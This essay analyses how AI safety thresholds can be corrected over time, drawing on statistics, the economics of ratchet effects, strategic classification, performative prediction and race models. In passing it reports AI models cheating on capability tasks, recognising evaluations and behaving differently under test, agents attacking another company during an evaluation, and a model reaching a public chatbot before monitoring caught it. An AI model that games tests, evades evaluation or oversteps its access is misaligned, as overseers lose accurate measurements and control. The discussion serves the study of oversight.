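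The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* makes this objection about AI in general. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. The essay argues that if AI kills everyone, it will generally be because this process failed, so people who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where it fails. This is a good argument about where to direct effort, but it doesn't show that the process is likely to fail.

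A delay between a model's release and the harm it causes is a problem even when society can recover from the harm. Suppose an attacker needs 18 months to turn a model's help into a weapon, and the developer releases a model every two months. By the time of the attack, the developer has released nine more models, each under a slightly looser standard than the last, because the rule counted every release as harmless. If the developer has published the models' weights, it cannot recall them by tightening the standard.

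Under the same equation, if capabilities rise faster than the standard, the event rate stays above the tolerated rate. If each new model needs strictness to be 0.001 higher than the last, strictness can keep up only if the event rate exceeds the tolerated rate by 0.001 / 0.1, or one percentage point. The event rate then stays at 2 percent. If each model needs 0.01 more, it stays at 11 percent. The extra harm keeps pushing the standard up until capabilities level off or the developer runs out of stronger safeguards.

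The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* is more optimistic that correction can keep up. It finds limits on how fast AI methods can be invented, developed into products and adopted across the economy. These limits could give institutions time to correct harms that grow with adoption, such as mistakes by AI systems in hospitals or courts. They help much less against an attacker, who does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology.

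If developers report only half of all harmful events, the rule brings the reported rate to 1 percent but leaves the true rate at 2 percent. If they report a tenth, the true rate is 10 percent, though the reported rate is still 1 percent. The definition of an event also matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses from each of several models and counted failures under three definitions. The narrowest covered only harmful answers, the next added failures to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. Gemma, Google's open model, failed to refuse in about 14 percent of responses but produced almost no gibberish, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6 percent. The definition a standard used would therefore affect how strict it became for each model.

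### How little a clean record proves

Rare disasters are hard to learn from because long periods without one are normal even when the risk is too high. If an event has probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no events in n independent trials, each with event probability p, falls to 5 percent when n × p is about 3. After n trials without an event, one can therefore rule out only event rates above about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. To support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, a surgeon needs about 3,000 operations without the complication, and a claim that it is below 1 in a million needs about three million.

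From thirty frontier model releases without a catastrophe, developers could conclude only that the risk is below about 10 percent per release. They could count queries instead of releases and get billions of trials, but the tolerated failure rate would then have to be far lower, because a rate of one in a million produces about 1,000 failures in a billion queries. And a billion questions from ordinary users are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could get from the model.

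Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should change someone's mind about whether a model produces harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. The test has 520 prompts, the same number as the public set AdvBench.

| Rates compared | What a clean test does to the odds |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | Favours the safer hypothesis about 14 times over |
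| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | Favours it 1.3 times over |
| 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 200,000 | Barely changes them (1.003 times) |

In the last case, a single harmful answer would roughly double the odds that the model was the more dangerous one, so one failure is stronger evidence than a test with no failures. The reverse is true for common harms, and Kaur concludes that current benchmarks can be adequate for them. The two-way rule already gives more weight to rare failures, since a harmful release moves strictness 99 times as far as a harmless one.

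The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Few people believe that one in ten frontier releases will cause a catastrophe, even though 30 releases without one cannot rule out that rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends combining a clean record with whatever else people know. It warns that a deliberately cautious limit can mislead later decisions, for example by making one danger look worse than another only because it has had fewer trials. This is sound advice, but for AI catastrophes the result then depends mostly on the prior estimate, which the developer usually chooses.

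### Near misses and test results

One remedy is to count near misses, meaning events that could have led to harm. Suppose society tolerates a catastrophe in 1 in 10,000 trials, and at most 1 in 100 near misses becomes a catastrophe. Keeping near misses below 1 in 100 trials is then enough. By the rule of three, checking this takes about 300 trials without a near miss, whereas checking the catastrophe rate directly takes about 30,000 trials without a catastrophe. Counting near misses also lets people correct the standard before a catastrophe happens.

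The harm avoided by tightening after near misses, instead of waiting for catastrophes, depends on the ratio between the two, which nobody has measured for AI. The ratio can also change. A safeguard that stops clumsy attempts to break into other systems will reduce near misses a lot, but it may not stop the rare attempt that is skilful enough to succeed.

People can also take a near miss as good news. On space shuttle flights before Challenger broke up in 1986, hot gas had eroded the seals of the booster rockets and leaked past them. In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised the use of those flights as evidence of safety, comparing it to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. The designers had not expected any erosion, so it was a warning that the equipment was behaving in ways nobody understood.

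A near miss gives information about both the danger and the barrier that stopped it. When OpenAI's monitoring caught a model that had reached a public chatbot in September 2026, the incident showed that the monitoring worked but the network restrictions did not. Counting only the monitoring's success would repeat the mistake that Feynman described.

Tests can produce evidence faster still, especially if testers look for failures. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Getting as much evidence from an ordinary benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the dangerous model would fail one prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one would fail one in 2,000. An attack that succeeds 90 percent of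 the time against both kinds of model gives no evidence about which kind is being tested. These numbers are illustrative, and testers seldom have a confirmed dangerous model on which to measure an attack's success rate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from each query by estimating the probability that it will produce harmful behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. It then extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest among the billions that users might send. This assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test, which is more reasonable for ordinary use than for a new kind of attack.

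*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers continue until an upper limit on the probability of a failure they have not yet seen falls below a threshold they chose in advance. Before any tests, the only valid limit is 100 percent, so the rule is a statistical form of the precautionary evidence standard. The simplest version assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Its result applies to real use only if users' inputs resemble the test inputs and the model behaves the same way in both settings.

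### Tightening ahead of the evidence

Another remedy is to start with a strict standard. In the worked example, a developer that starts at a strictness of 0 could cause up to 21 harmful events over 1,100 releases, while one that starts at 1 could cause at most 11. The drawback is that if the models turn out to be harmless, the developer needs 1,000 clean releases to relax the standard completely. That delay may well be worth accepting if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

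For a catastrophe that allows no recovery, even a strict initial threshold is not enough, because the two-way rule would still relax it after a run of clean releases, which provides almost no evidence of safety. The developer would need another reason to loosen the threshold, such as evidence that a particular safeguard works. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) argues that rules for AI should prepare for rare and extreme harms in advance, and criticises proposals such as the EU's AI Act for dealing mainly with immediate risks.

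To tighten a threshold before a bad outcome, someone has to estimate a risk that has not yet materialised. Papadatos, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, compares current AI practice to nuclear safety before 1975, which relied on qualitative judgement. SaferAI wants developers to adopt quantitative models, as the nuclear industry did, and has built nine for cyberattacks that use AI.

Such models help by letting people study the steps to a disaster separately. If a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, the overall chance is 1 in a million. By the rule of three, checking each step takes about 30 trials without a success, or 180 in total, compared with three million for the whole chain. However, the trials at each step have to represent attackers who have already completed the earlier steps, and those attackers are probably more skilled than average.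 If they succeeded half the time at each of the last three steps, the overall risk would be 125 times higher.

A developer that tightens early may also choose the wrong safeguards, because it has to guess which precautions would prevent a harm it has never seen. This is a reason to prefer early measures that work against many kinds of harm, such as monitoring and protecting the weights, and that the developer can withdraw if they turn out to be useless.

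### Should developers release early and revise?

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should develop safety frameworks the way they develop software, by publishing an imperfect version, trying it, and improving it as they notice problems. He concedes that if-then commitments are often vague and poorly justified. But other industries took decades to develop their established methods, and he thinks it would be unattractive either to halt AI for that long or to leave it without risk management in the meantime. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

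His strongest point is that well-grounded answers about AI-assisted weapons may not be available until there are models that clearly pose the danger. If companies waited for those answers, they would have no tests or safeguards ready when they needed them. He suggests that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list. Anthropic now revises its framework more often. It took 13 months to produce its second version, but published five versions between February and July 2026.

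The number of revisions is a poor measure of progress towards an adequate standard, because a company learns that a safeguard is burdensome much faster than it learns that the safeguard is too weak. Engineers notice within weeks that a test takes too long, and customers complain when a classifier blocks a harmless question. Evidence that a safeguard was too weak to prevent a catastrophe may come only once, after the catastrophe has happened. So a company that responds honestly to everything it learns will tend to remove requirements that proved burdensome and keep gaps that have not yet hurt anyone. Even if developers acted in good faith, this could explain some of the loosening they have attributed to better understanding.

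Karnofsky could reply that near misses and tests fill this gap, and in 2026 they partly did. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after an attack that caused no known injuries, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests. This kind of correction works best for dangers that appear in milder forms first, such as a model overstepping its permissions in small ways. A developer may get no warning before a model helps one person make a pathogen.

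Karnofsky acknowledges that governments find it harder to revise their rules, because each change to a law starts a new political fight. He suggests that governments require companies to have risk-management practices with certain broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. The American state laws do roughly this. Governments could also set up expert institutes with limited powers, or pass laws that guide courts on liability.

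Revision can also change the goal. In the two-way rule, the average event rate converges on the tolerated rate r only because r stays fixed while strictness moves. A developer that may also raise r can meet its target without preventing any harm. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic's February 2026 revision for abandoning the promise to pause. Even if Karnofsky is right that the promise was a mistake, the revision replaced the aim of keeping risk acceptable, whereas the earlier change to the testing interval altered only how Anthropic pursued that aim. The case for quick iteration is much stronger for changes in method, since a company can see within months whether a new testing schedule works.

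## What happens when developers and models adapt to the threshold?

Correcting a safety standard takes evidence, and most evidence about dangerous AI models comes from the companies that the standard restricts. A developer that expects an honest finding to bring expensive requirements has a reason to test less or to interpret unclear results in its own favour. Models also adapt, because training reinforces whatever scores well, even if the score no longer reflects ability. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in ordinary use. A threshold can therefore stay in place while the measurements behind it stop reflecting what models can do or how they behave.

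### The ratchet effect

In centrally planned economies, planners rewarded a factory for beating its target, then used that result to set a higher target. Managers responded by underproducing to keep later targets low, which economists call the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled how a manager weighs a larger reward now against higher targets later.

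A simple version shows how much of the reward survives. A factory earns a bonus b for every unit by which it beats its target, and each year planners move the target by a fraction λ of the surplus:

next target = current target + λ × (output − current target)

Suppose the factory makes one extra unit this year and then returns to its usual output. It earns an extra b now, but next year's target is higher by λ, so it loses b × λ. The target then drifts back. It is still λ(1 − λ) higher in the second year, λ(1 − λ)² higher in the third, and so on. Let r now stand for the yearly discount rate, so that a dollar next year is worth 1 / (1 + r) today. The lost bonuses are worth

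b × [λ / (1 + r) + λ(1 − λ) / (1 + r)² + λ(1 − λ)² / (1 + r)³ + …] = b × λ / (r + λ)

and the factory keeps

b − b × λ / (r + λ) = b × r / (r + λ)

With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, this is 0.1 / 0.6, or one-sixth of the bonus. The manager still gains from the extra unit, but harder targets cancel most of the reward.

The faster planners revise the target, the less of the bonus the factory keeps. If they moved the target by half the surplus every quarter, the discount rate per revision would be only about 0.024, and the factory would keep about 5 percent of the bonus. If they moved it by a twentieth of the surplus once a year, the factory would keep two-thirds. So revising safety frameworks often, as Karnofsky recommends, has a drawback, at least when the revisions respond to what a developer has learned about its own models.

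This calculation assumes that planners follow a fixed rule that the factory knows. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, object that planners usually don't commit to a rule. In their two-period model, a firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner knows only the odds. While the planner is unsure, it has to offer terms that even an unproductive firm would accept, and a productive firm makes a profit on those terms. Once the firm's output reveals that it is productive, the planner can tighten the terms until the profit is gone. A productive firm may therefore imitate an unproductive one in the first period.

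The planner can still get the truth, but it has to offer better terms. Freixas and colleagues show that it may choose a first-period scheme that would be a poor choice if there were no second period, and that we should expect it to pay more for extra output than it otherwise would. A government that wants candid reports from AI developers has the same difficulty. It can promise not to use the reports as grounds for stricter rules, but developers know that a later legislature could break the promise.

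*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) provides some experimental support for the theory. It found substantial ratchet effects without competition between firms or workers, and almost none with it. This held whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. Workers who can take their talent to another firm presumably have less to fear from revealing it. An AI developer can choose among customers but can't easily choose another government for the same market, so the ratchet effect seems more likely to persist for legal duties than for commercial ones.

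### Testing less and concluding less

Unlike a factory manager, who hides ability by producing less, an AI developer rarely wants a weaker model, because customers pay for ability. The developer is more likely to hold back information about dangerous abilities. This is hard when the dangerous ability is also a selling point. A company that advertises a model's skill at programming can't easily claim that the model is poor at finding flaws in software. But few customers pay for help with pathogens, so a developer would lose little business by never finding out how much its model can help.

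According to GovAI, Anthropic made a similar argument about itself when it defended version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the earlier policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This could have misled outsiders about the risk. GovAI adds that if Anthropic had retained the promise to pause and relied on its exception for careless rivals, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

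A developer's incentive to test a model depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of being dangerous, and the safeguards for a dangerous model cost $50 million. The developer could run another test, at negligible cost, that would settle whether the model is dangerous.

| Rule | Cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Effect of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
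| Safeguards only if a test shows the danger | $0 | $20 million | Costs $20 million |
| Safeguards unless a test rules the danger out | $50 million | $20 million | Saves $30 million |

The precautionary rule rewards developers for testing, but a developer that interprets its own unclear result still saves the full $50 million by calling it a pass. This is an argument for having someone independent interpret the results, even if the developer runs the tests.

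The record doesn't settle whether such incentives have changed any decision. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, nine months after it had removed most of the duties attached to that finding. One would expect this timing if burdensome duties had discouraged earlier declarations. But AI had also advanced quickly in those nine months, which is enough to explain it. And Anthropic had accepted the burden of ASL-3 in 2025, when its tests were inconclusive.

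OpenAI's decision to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity is better evidence against the worry, since its framework's strictest requirements applied at that level. But OpenAI itself also decided which safeguards were sufficient, and it began releasing the model the same week, so the classification may have constrained it less than the framework's wording suggests.

Removing the duties makes it easier for developers to be honest. In the factory example, setting λ = 0 lets the manager keep the whole bonus, but the target then never moves, however much the planner learns. A capability threshold that triggers no duties has the same drawback, because developers can truthfully report that they have crossed it and carry on as before.

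Larger corrections bring a lax standard up to an adequate level sooner, but they also give developers more reason to hide harmful events. If a rule raises strictness by 0.099 after a harmful release and lowers it by 0.001 after a harmless one, a developer that hides one harmful event starts its next release with strictness 0.1 lower than if it had reported the event. A standard that reacts strongly to incidents therefore depends more on other people noticing them, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

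### Raising the bar against gaming

A regulator that suspects developers of preparing for its tests can demand better results from everyone. Researchers in strategic classification study this response, usually in settings such as lending, where applicants open extra credit lines to improve their scores.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) models an institution that publishes its decision rule and people who can spend money or effort to look better under it. The institution accepts anyone whose apparent chance of being qualified is above a threshold. If nobody games the rule, a threshold of 50 percent produces the fewest mistakes. If people do game it, the most accurate threshold is at least 50 percent and often higher. The paper defines the "social burden" as the average amount of money or effort that qualified people would have to spend to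 be accepted. It proves that any threshold more accurate than the 50 percent threshold increases this burden.

To see why, suppose acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising one's apparent chance by 10 percentage points costs 0.4. Nobody will spend more than 1, so applicants will gain at most 25 points. With a threshold of 50 percent, everyone whose real chance is at least 25 percent gets in. The institution can restore the intended line by raising the threshold to 75 percent, which only people with a real chance of at least 50 percent will reach. But an applicant at 60 percent, who met the old threshold without spending anything, now has to spend 0.6 to meet the new one.

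The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and Milli and colleagues find that this gap grows as the institution becomes more accurate. They conclude that the best threshold usually lies between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of a high threshold is having to provide more evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. If some developers train their models to do well on the safety tests, a regulator may require more tests from everyone, and developers with safe models have to pay for them too. Small companies would probably find this hardest, because the same testing bill is a larger share of their revenue.

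However, the institution in the paper treats wrongly accepting someone as no worse than wrongly rejecting them. For dangerous AI models, a missed danger could easily be twenty times as bad as a false alarm. A model should then be released without extra safeguards only if it is at least 95 percent likely to be safe, so the regulator could raise the threshold by only five points. If developers can still improve a model's apparent chance of being safe by 25 points, even a threshold of 100 percent lets through models whose real chance is 75 percent.

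No pass mark can solve that problem, so the regulator has to make the result harder to influence, until preparation can gain a developer no more than 5 points. Before raising the pass mark for the most serious dangers, a regulator should therefore work on tests that are hard to prepare for.

### When repeated revision settles

Developers will adapt to a revised threshold too, and the regulator may have to revise it again. Researchers have studied mathematically whether this kind of cycle ever stops, for predictions in general. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) considers predictions that change the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the new data, its decisions change, which changes the data again.

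The paper proves that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where the symbols have these meanings:

- **ε (sensitivity)** is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the least curvature of the error, or how sharply mistakes grow as the settings move away from their best values.
- **β (smoothness)** is the most that the slope of the error can change when the data or the settings change by one unit.

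If people do not react too strongly to the model, and the data clearly favour one setting over others, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ / γ, which is less than one.

A made-up example illustrates the condition. Suppose an evaluator sets each new pass mark at the average score of the latest models. Developers prepare for the current mark, so their models average 40 points plus ε points for every point of the mark. If the evaluator minimises squared error, γ / β equals 1. With ε = 0.5, the pass mark rises from 40 to 60, 70 and 75, and gradually approaches 80. With ε = 1.2, it rises from 40 to 88 and then to about 146, and keeps rising as long as the scale allows.

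*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, would put the difference down to what researchers call the performative effect, another name for ε.

 As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also points out, retraining has no guarantee of settling if any one of the paper's assumptions fails.

Perdomo and colleagues give examples of such failures. In one, everyone's behaviour flips as soon as the model crosses a cutoff, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A safety standard could do something similar. If a strict standard prevented every incident, it might look unnecessary, and the incidents would return if a government relaxed it. In another example, the error has no curvature, so γ is zero, and retraining swings between extremes however weakly people react. Rare catastrophes seem to come close to this case, because a long record without incidents is almost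 as likely under a poor standard as under a good one.

A standard may settle in the wrong place. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce different data and make fewer mistakes overall. In the paper's example, a biased coin's odds respond to the forecast, and ε measures how strongly. The stable and best settings coincide only when ε is zero, and the gap between them shrinks as ε falls. With a bias of 0.2 and an ε of 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25, while the best setting is about 0.33. So if developers and regulators have both stopped asking for changes to a threshold, they may just have got used to it, and it could still be too lax.

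Evidence that doesn't react to the standard helps. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies data that respond only in part, and finds a weaker condition:

ε < γ / ((1 − α) × β)

Here α measures how much of the data stays the same whatever the model does. If α is one-half, the limit on sensitivity doubles. The runaway pass mark with ε = 1.2 would then settle, because each round would multiply the remaining distance by 0.6. An evaluator could try to raise α by including tests that developers can't prepare for. But nobody seems to have measured α or ε for AI safety tests, so a regulator can't yet use the theory to work out how close its thresholds are to the limit.

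### Tests under strain

There are already signs that AI models have become harder to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. If a framework had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, about a week's work, whether the model had crossed it would have depended only on the scoring rule.

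Neither end of the range is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task has shown neither that it can do the task nor that it can't. The cheating is also a warning sign, since a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules too, and a single number for ability does not measure that risk.

Models can also become better at recognising tests. OpenAI saw this evaluation awareness rise during one of its training runs, and Anthropic considered it a possible reason for Claude Opus 4.6's slightly lower results in its uplift trials. A language model may learn this in training without anyone intending it, whereas carmakers had to design cars to detect emissions tests.

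Evaluation awareness matters most for tests that developers use to rule out a danger. With the figures from Kaur's example, a dangerous model passes a test of dangerous ability 90 percent of the time and a harmless one 10 percent, so a failure multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by nine. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and always fails when it does, it passes only 45 percent of the time, and a failure multiplies those odds by 1.6. If it recognises the test nine times out of ten, a failure is almost no evidence that the model is harmless. Developers have relied on failed tests as their strongest evidence of safety, so they need to know how often a model recognises a test before they can rule out a danger.

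In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, no longer measured coding ability well. It found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores, and that many of the problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Evaluators can replace a benchmark like this, but any threshold defined by a score on it must then be redefined, and the developer may be the one who does so.

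### A simulated market for AI evaluation

Adaptation is hard to study in the real world because nobody can rerun the same few years with different tests. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built a simulation at Stanford that can be rerun this way. It contains six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run covers 40 monthly rounds, or a little over three years.

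In the main version, language models make decisions for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern the customers and the media. In a second version, fixed rules govern everyone. Each developer divides its budget between research, safety and its product. It sees its benchmark scores but not exactly which skills each benchmark rewards, so it guesses from past results and invests accordingly. Customers choose partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on what the model can do for them.

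The benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than the average customer does. As developers pursue higher scores, their models come to fit the benchmarks better than they fit customers' needs. This can happen even if no developer intends to cheat, because companies are rewarded for scores that measure the wrong mix of skills.

Incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 trigger the regulator's low, medium and high responses, which range from voluntary commitments and public advisories to audits and sanctions. A critical incident can bring an immediate investigation. An audit can't block a release, but it makes the developer's research 15 percent less efficient for three rounds.

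In one run that Dave and colleagues describe in detail, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round because of a critical incident. The regulator commissioned an audit five rounds later. Customers reacted faster than the regulator, but they also came back, and by the end the developer had recovered to about 68 percent of the market. A single run can't show how common this would be, and customers might react much less to a danger that mostly threatened other people.

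The main experiment tested whether private test sets, which developers can't study, keep scores closer to what customers experience. When language models made the decisions, moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed the gap between score and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap in all ten runs on the other three, which covered instruction-following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Results were similar when fixed rules made the decisions, with the gap narrowing on nine benchmarks.

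The wider gaps arose because the private tests weighted skills slightly differently from the public ones. Clinical reasoning depends mostly on knowledge, but the developers had invested more in general reasoning. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. If a public test weights knowledge at 65 percent and reasoning at 35 percent, the model's overall score is 0.57. If the private test weights them equally, the score rises to 0.60, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. When the researchers kept the weights the same and changed only how the evaluator reported results, the consistent pattern disappeared.

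The results also depended on which benchmarks the simulation began with. When the opening set included a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the version with fixed rules. Dave and colleagues therefore call the simulation a generator of hypotheses. They chose many of its inputs themselves, including the skills that each benchmark measures, and the simulation calculates customer satisfaction rather than using reports from real customers. They also could not compare it with a real market in which the same tests were public in one case and private in another.

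The simulation includes a regulator but provides only limited evidence about safety thresholds. The incident rates that trigger a response stay fixed in all the reported runs, so the runs don't test whether a regulator that revises them would reach an adequate level. The simulation also leaves out the internal capability tests on which developers base their safety decisions. The researchers described the private tests neutrally to the simulated developers, so it is unknown how the results would change if developers deliberately tried to work out what those tests rewarded.

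Still, its main finding suggests a problem to look for in tests of dangerous abilities. For example, a private biology test might reward general reasoning more than the practical laboratory knowledge that an attacker lacks. Because current models reason well, the test would overstate the danger and could trigger safeguards too early. If it gave more weight to a skill that models lack but attackers already have, it would understate the danger. An evaluator could check for either error by comparing test scores with the results of supervised laboratory trials in which novices work on harmless organisms with the model's help.

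## When does competition push standards down, and when up?

Developers adapt to each other as well as to tests. In formal models of an AI race, competition lowers safety when the first to finish takes most of the prize and skipping precautions saves time. Competition can also raise standards if companies copy a rival's safeguards as readily as its shortcuts. Between 2023 and late 2026, AI developers quickly matched some of each other's promises, but there is little sign that they matched each other's delays.

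### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Their race depends on four quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **µ** measures how much ability matters. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
- **s** is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
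- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That helps a team little when µ, the largest possible difference in capability between teams, is 10, but it can outweigh any advantage in capability when µ is 0.5.

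In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

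s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

Each team chooses a safety level equal to µ (the importance of capability relative to safety) divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity (how much each minds a rival winning). If the result is more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team has a one-in-four chance of building an AI that works, compared with one in two if both had kept every precaution. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

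The result changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to consider the second-place team, and the leader's safety level is its lead over that team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
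|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity generally raise the chance of disaster. But extra teams can lower it if ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. When the importance of ability (µ) is 4 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. This is because the winner of a larger field is more likely to be strong enough not to take risks with safety.

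Less intuitively, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the table, the risk is highest, or tied for highest, when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. But with two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, it is 67 percent when they know each other's capabilities and 78 percent when each knows only its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish benchmark scores with each release, so they are closer to the last column, where everyone knows everything. The finding is about capabilities, so it gives developers no reason to hide their safeguards.

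The paper also describes how teams might reach these levels by repeatedly cutting their precautions slightly in response to one another. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect, though it is unrelated to the ratchet effect in which factory managers hide their ability. The slide doesn't necessarily end at zero precautions, because at some point another cut would add more danger than the extra speed is worth.

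The race model's conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that one team wins everything in a single race. Real AI companies share a market, and a company that comes second this year can still earn billions and try again, which weakens the incentive to take risks. But the model is too optimistic in also assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any company had won the race. The model also leaves out customers, employees and regulators, any of whom might punish a careless team before the race is over.

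### When unsafe conduct spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single decision with a race of many rounds, in which developers copy whatever earns the most. Developers meet in pairs and share a small market benefit each round, and the first to complete all the rounds wins a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, which the paper also calls s, but it loses all its earnings with probability p.

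When the prize is close and far larger than the earnings along the way, two comparisons decide the outcome. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe ones also split it, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for both when

1 > s × (1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s

Which behaviour spreads also depends on what happens when the two types meet, because the unsafe developer then takes the whole prize. Suppose each type races once against a safe rival and once against an unsafe one. The safe developer earns half a prize in total. The unsafe developer earns one and a half, s times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Safe conduct spreads only when

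0.5 > 1.5 × s × (1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. When p is between these limits, everyone would do better if all developers were safe, but unsafe development takes over. At p = 0.6, for example, two unsafe developers earn 60 percent of what two safe ones would. But an unsafe developer earns 0.9 over its two races, compared with 0.5 for a safe one, so others copy it.

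With five developers in each race, the upper limit rises to 0.94, while the lower limit stays at 0.33. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins. Here Han and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous.

When p is below 0.33, unsafe development is both the most profitable choice and the one that spreads, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation there could do harm. This conclusion depends on whose losses count. In the main version of their model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. They also try spreading the loss to the other racers, which leaves both limits unchanged in a short race, but people outside the race lose nothing in either version. Suppose a disaster also cost the public nine times what a successful unsafe developer would have earned. Safety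 would then be better for society whenever p was above about 0.033, a tenth of the original limit. Developers would still copy unsafe conduct until p reached 0.78, because they wouldn't bear the public's losses.

The effect of detecting unsafe work also depends on the length of the race. If the prize is very far away, developers live on what they earn each round, and being caught costs them income they depend on. In the paper's standard example, where unsafe work is never detected, developers that are always safe out-compete those that are always unsafe only if p is above 0.64. If half of all unsafe rounds are detected, safe developers win at any level of risk. In a short race, detection makes almost no difference, because a few rounds' income is trivial next to the prize.

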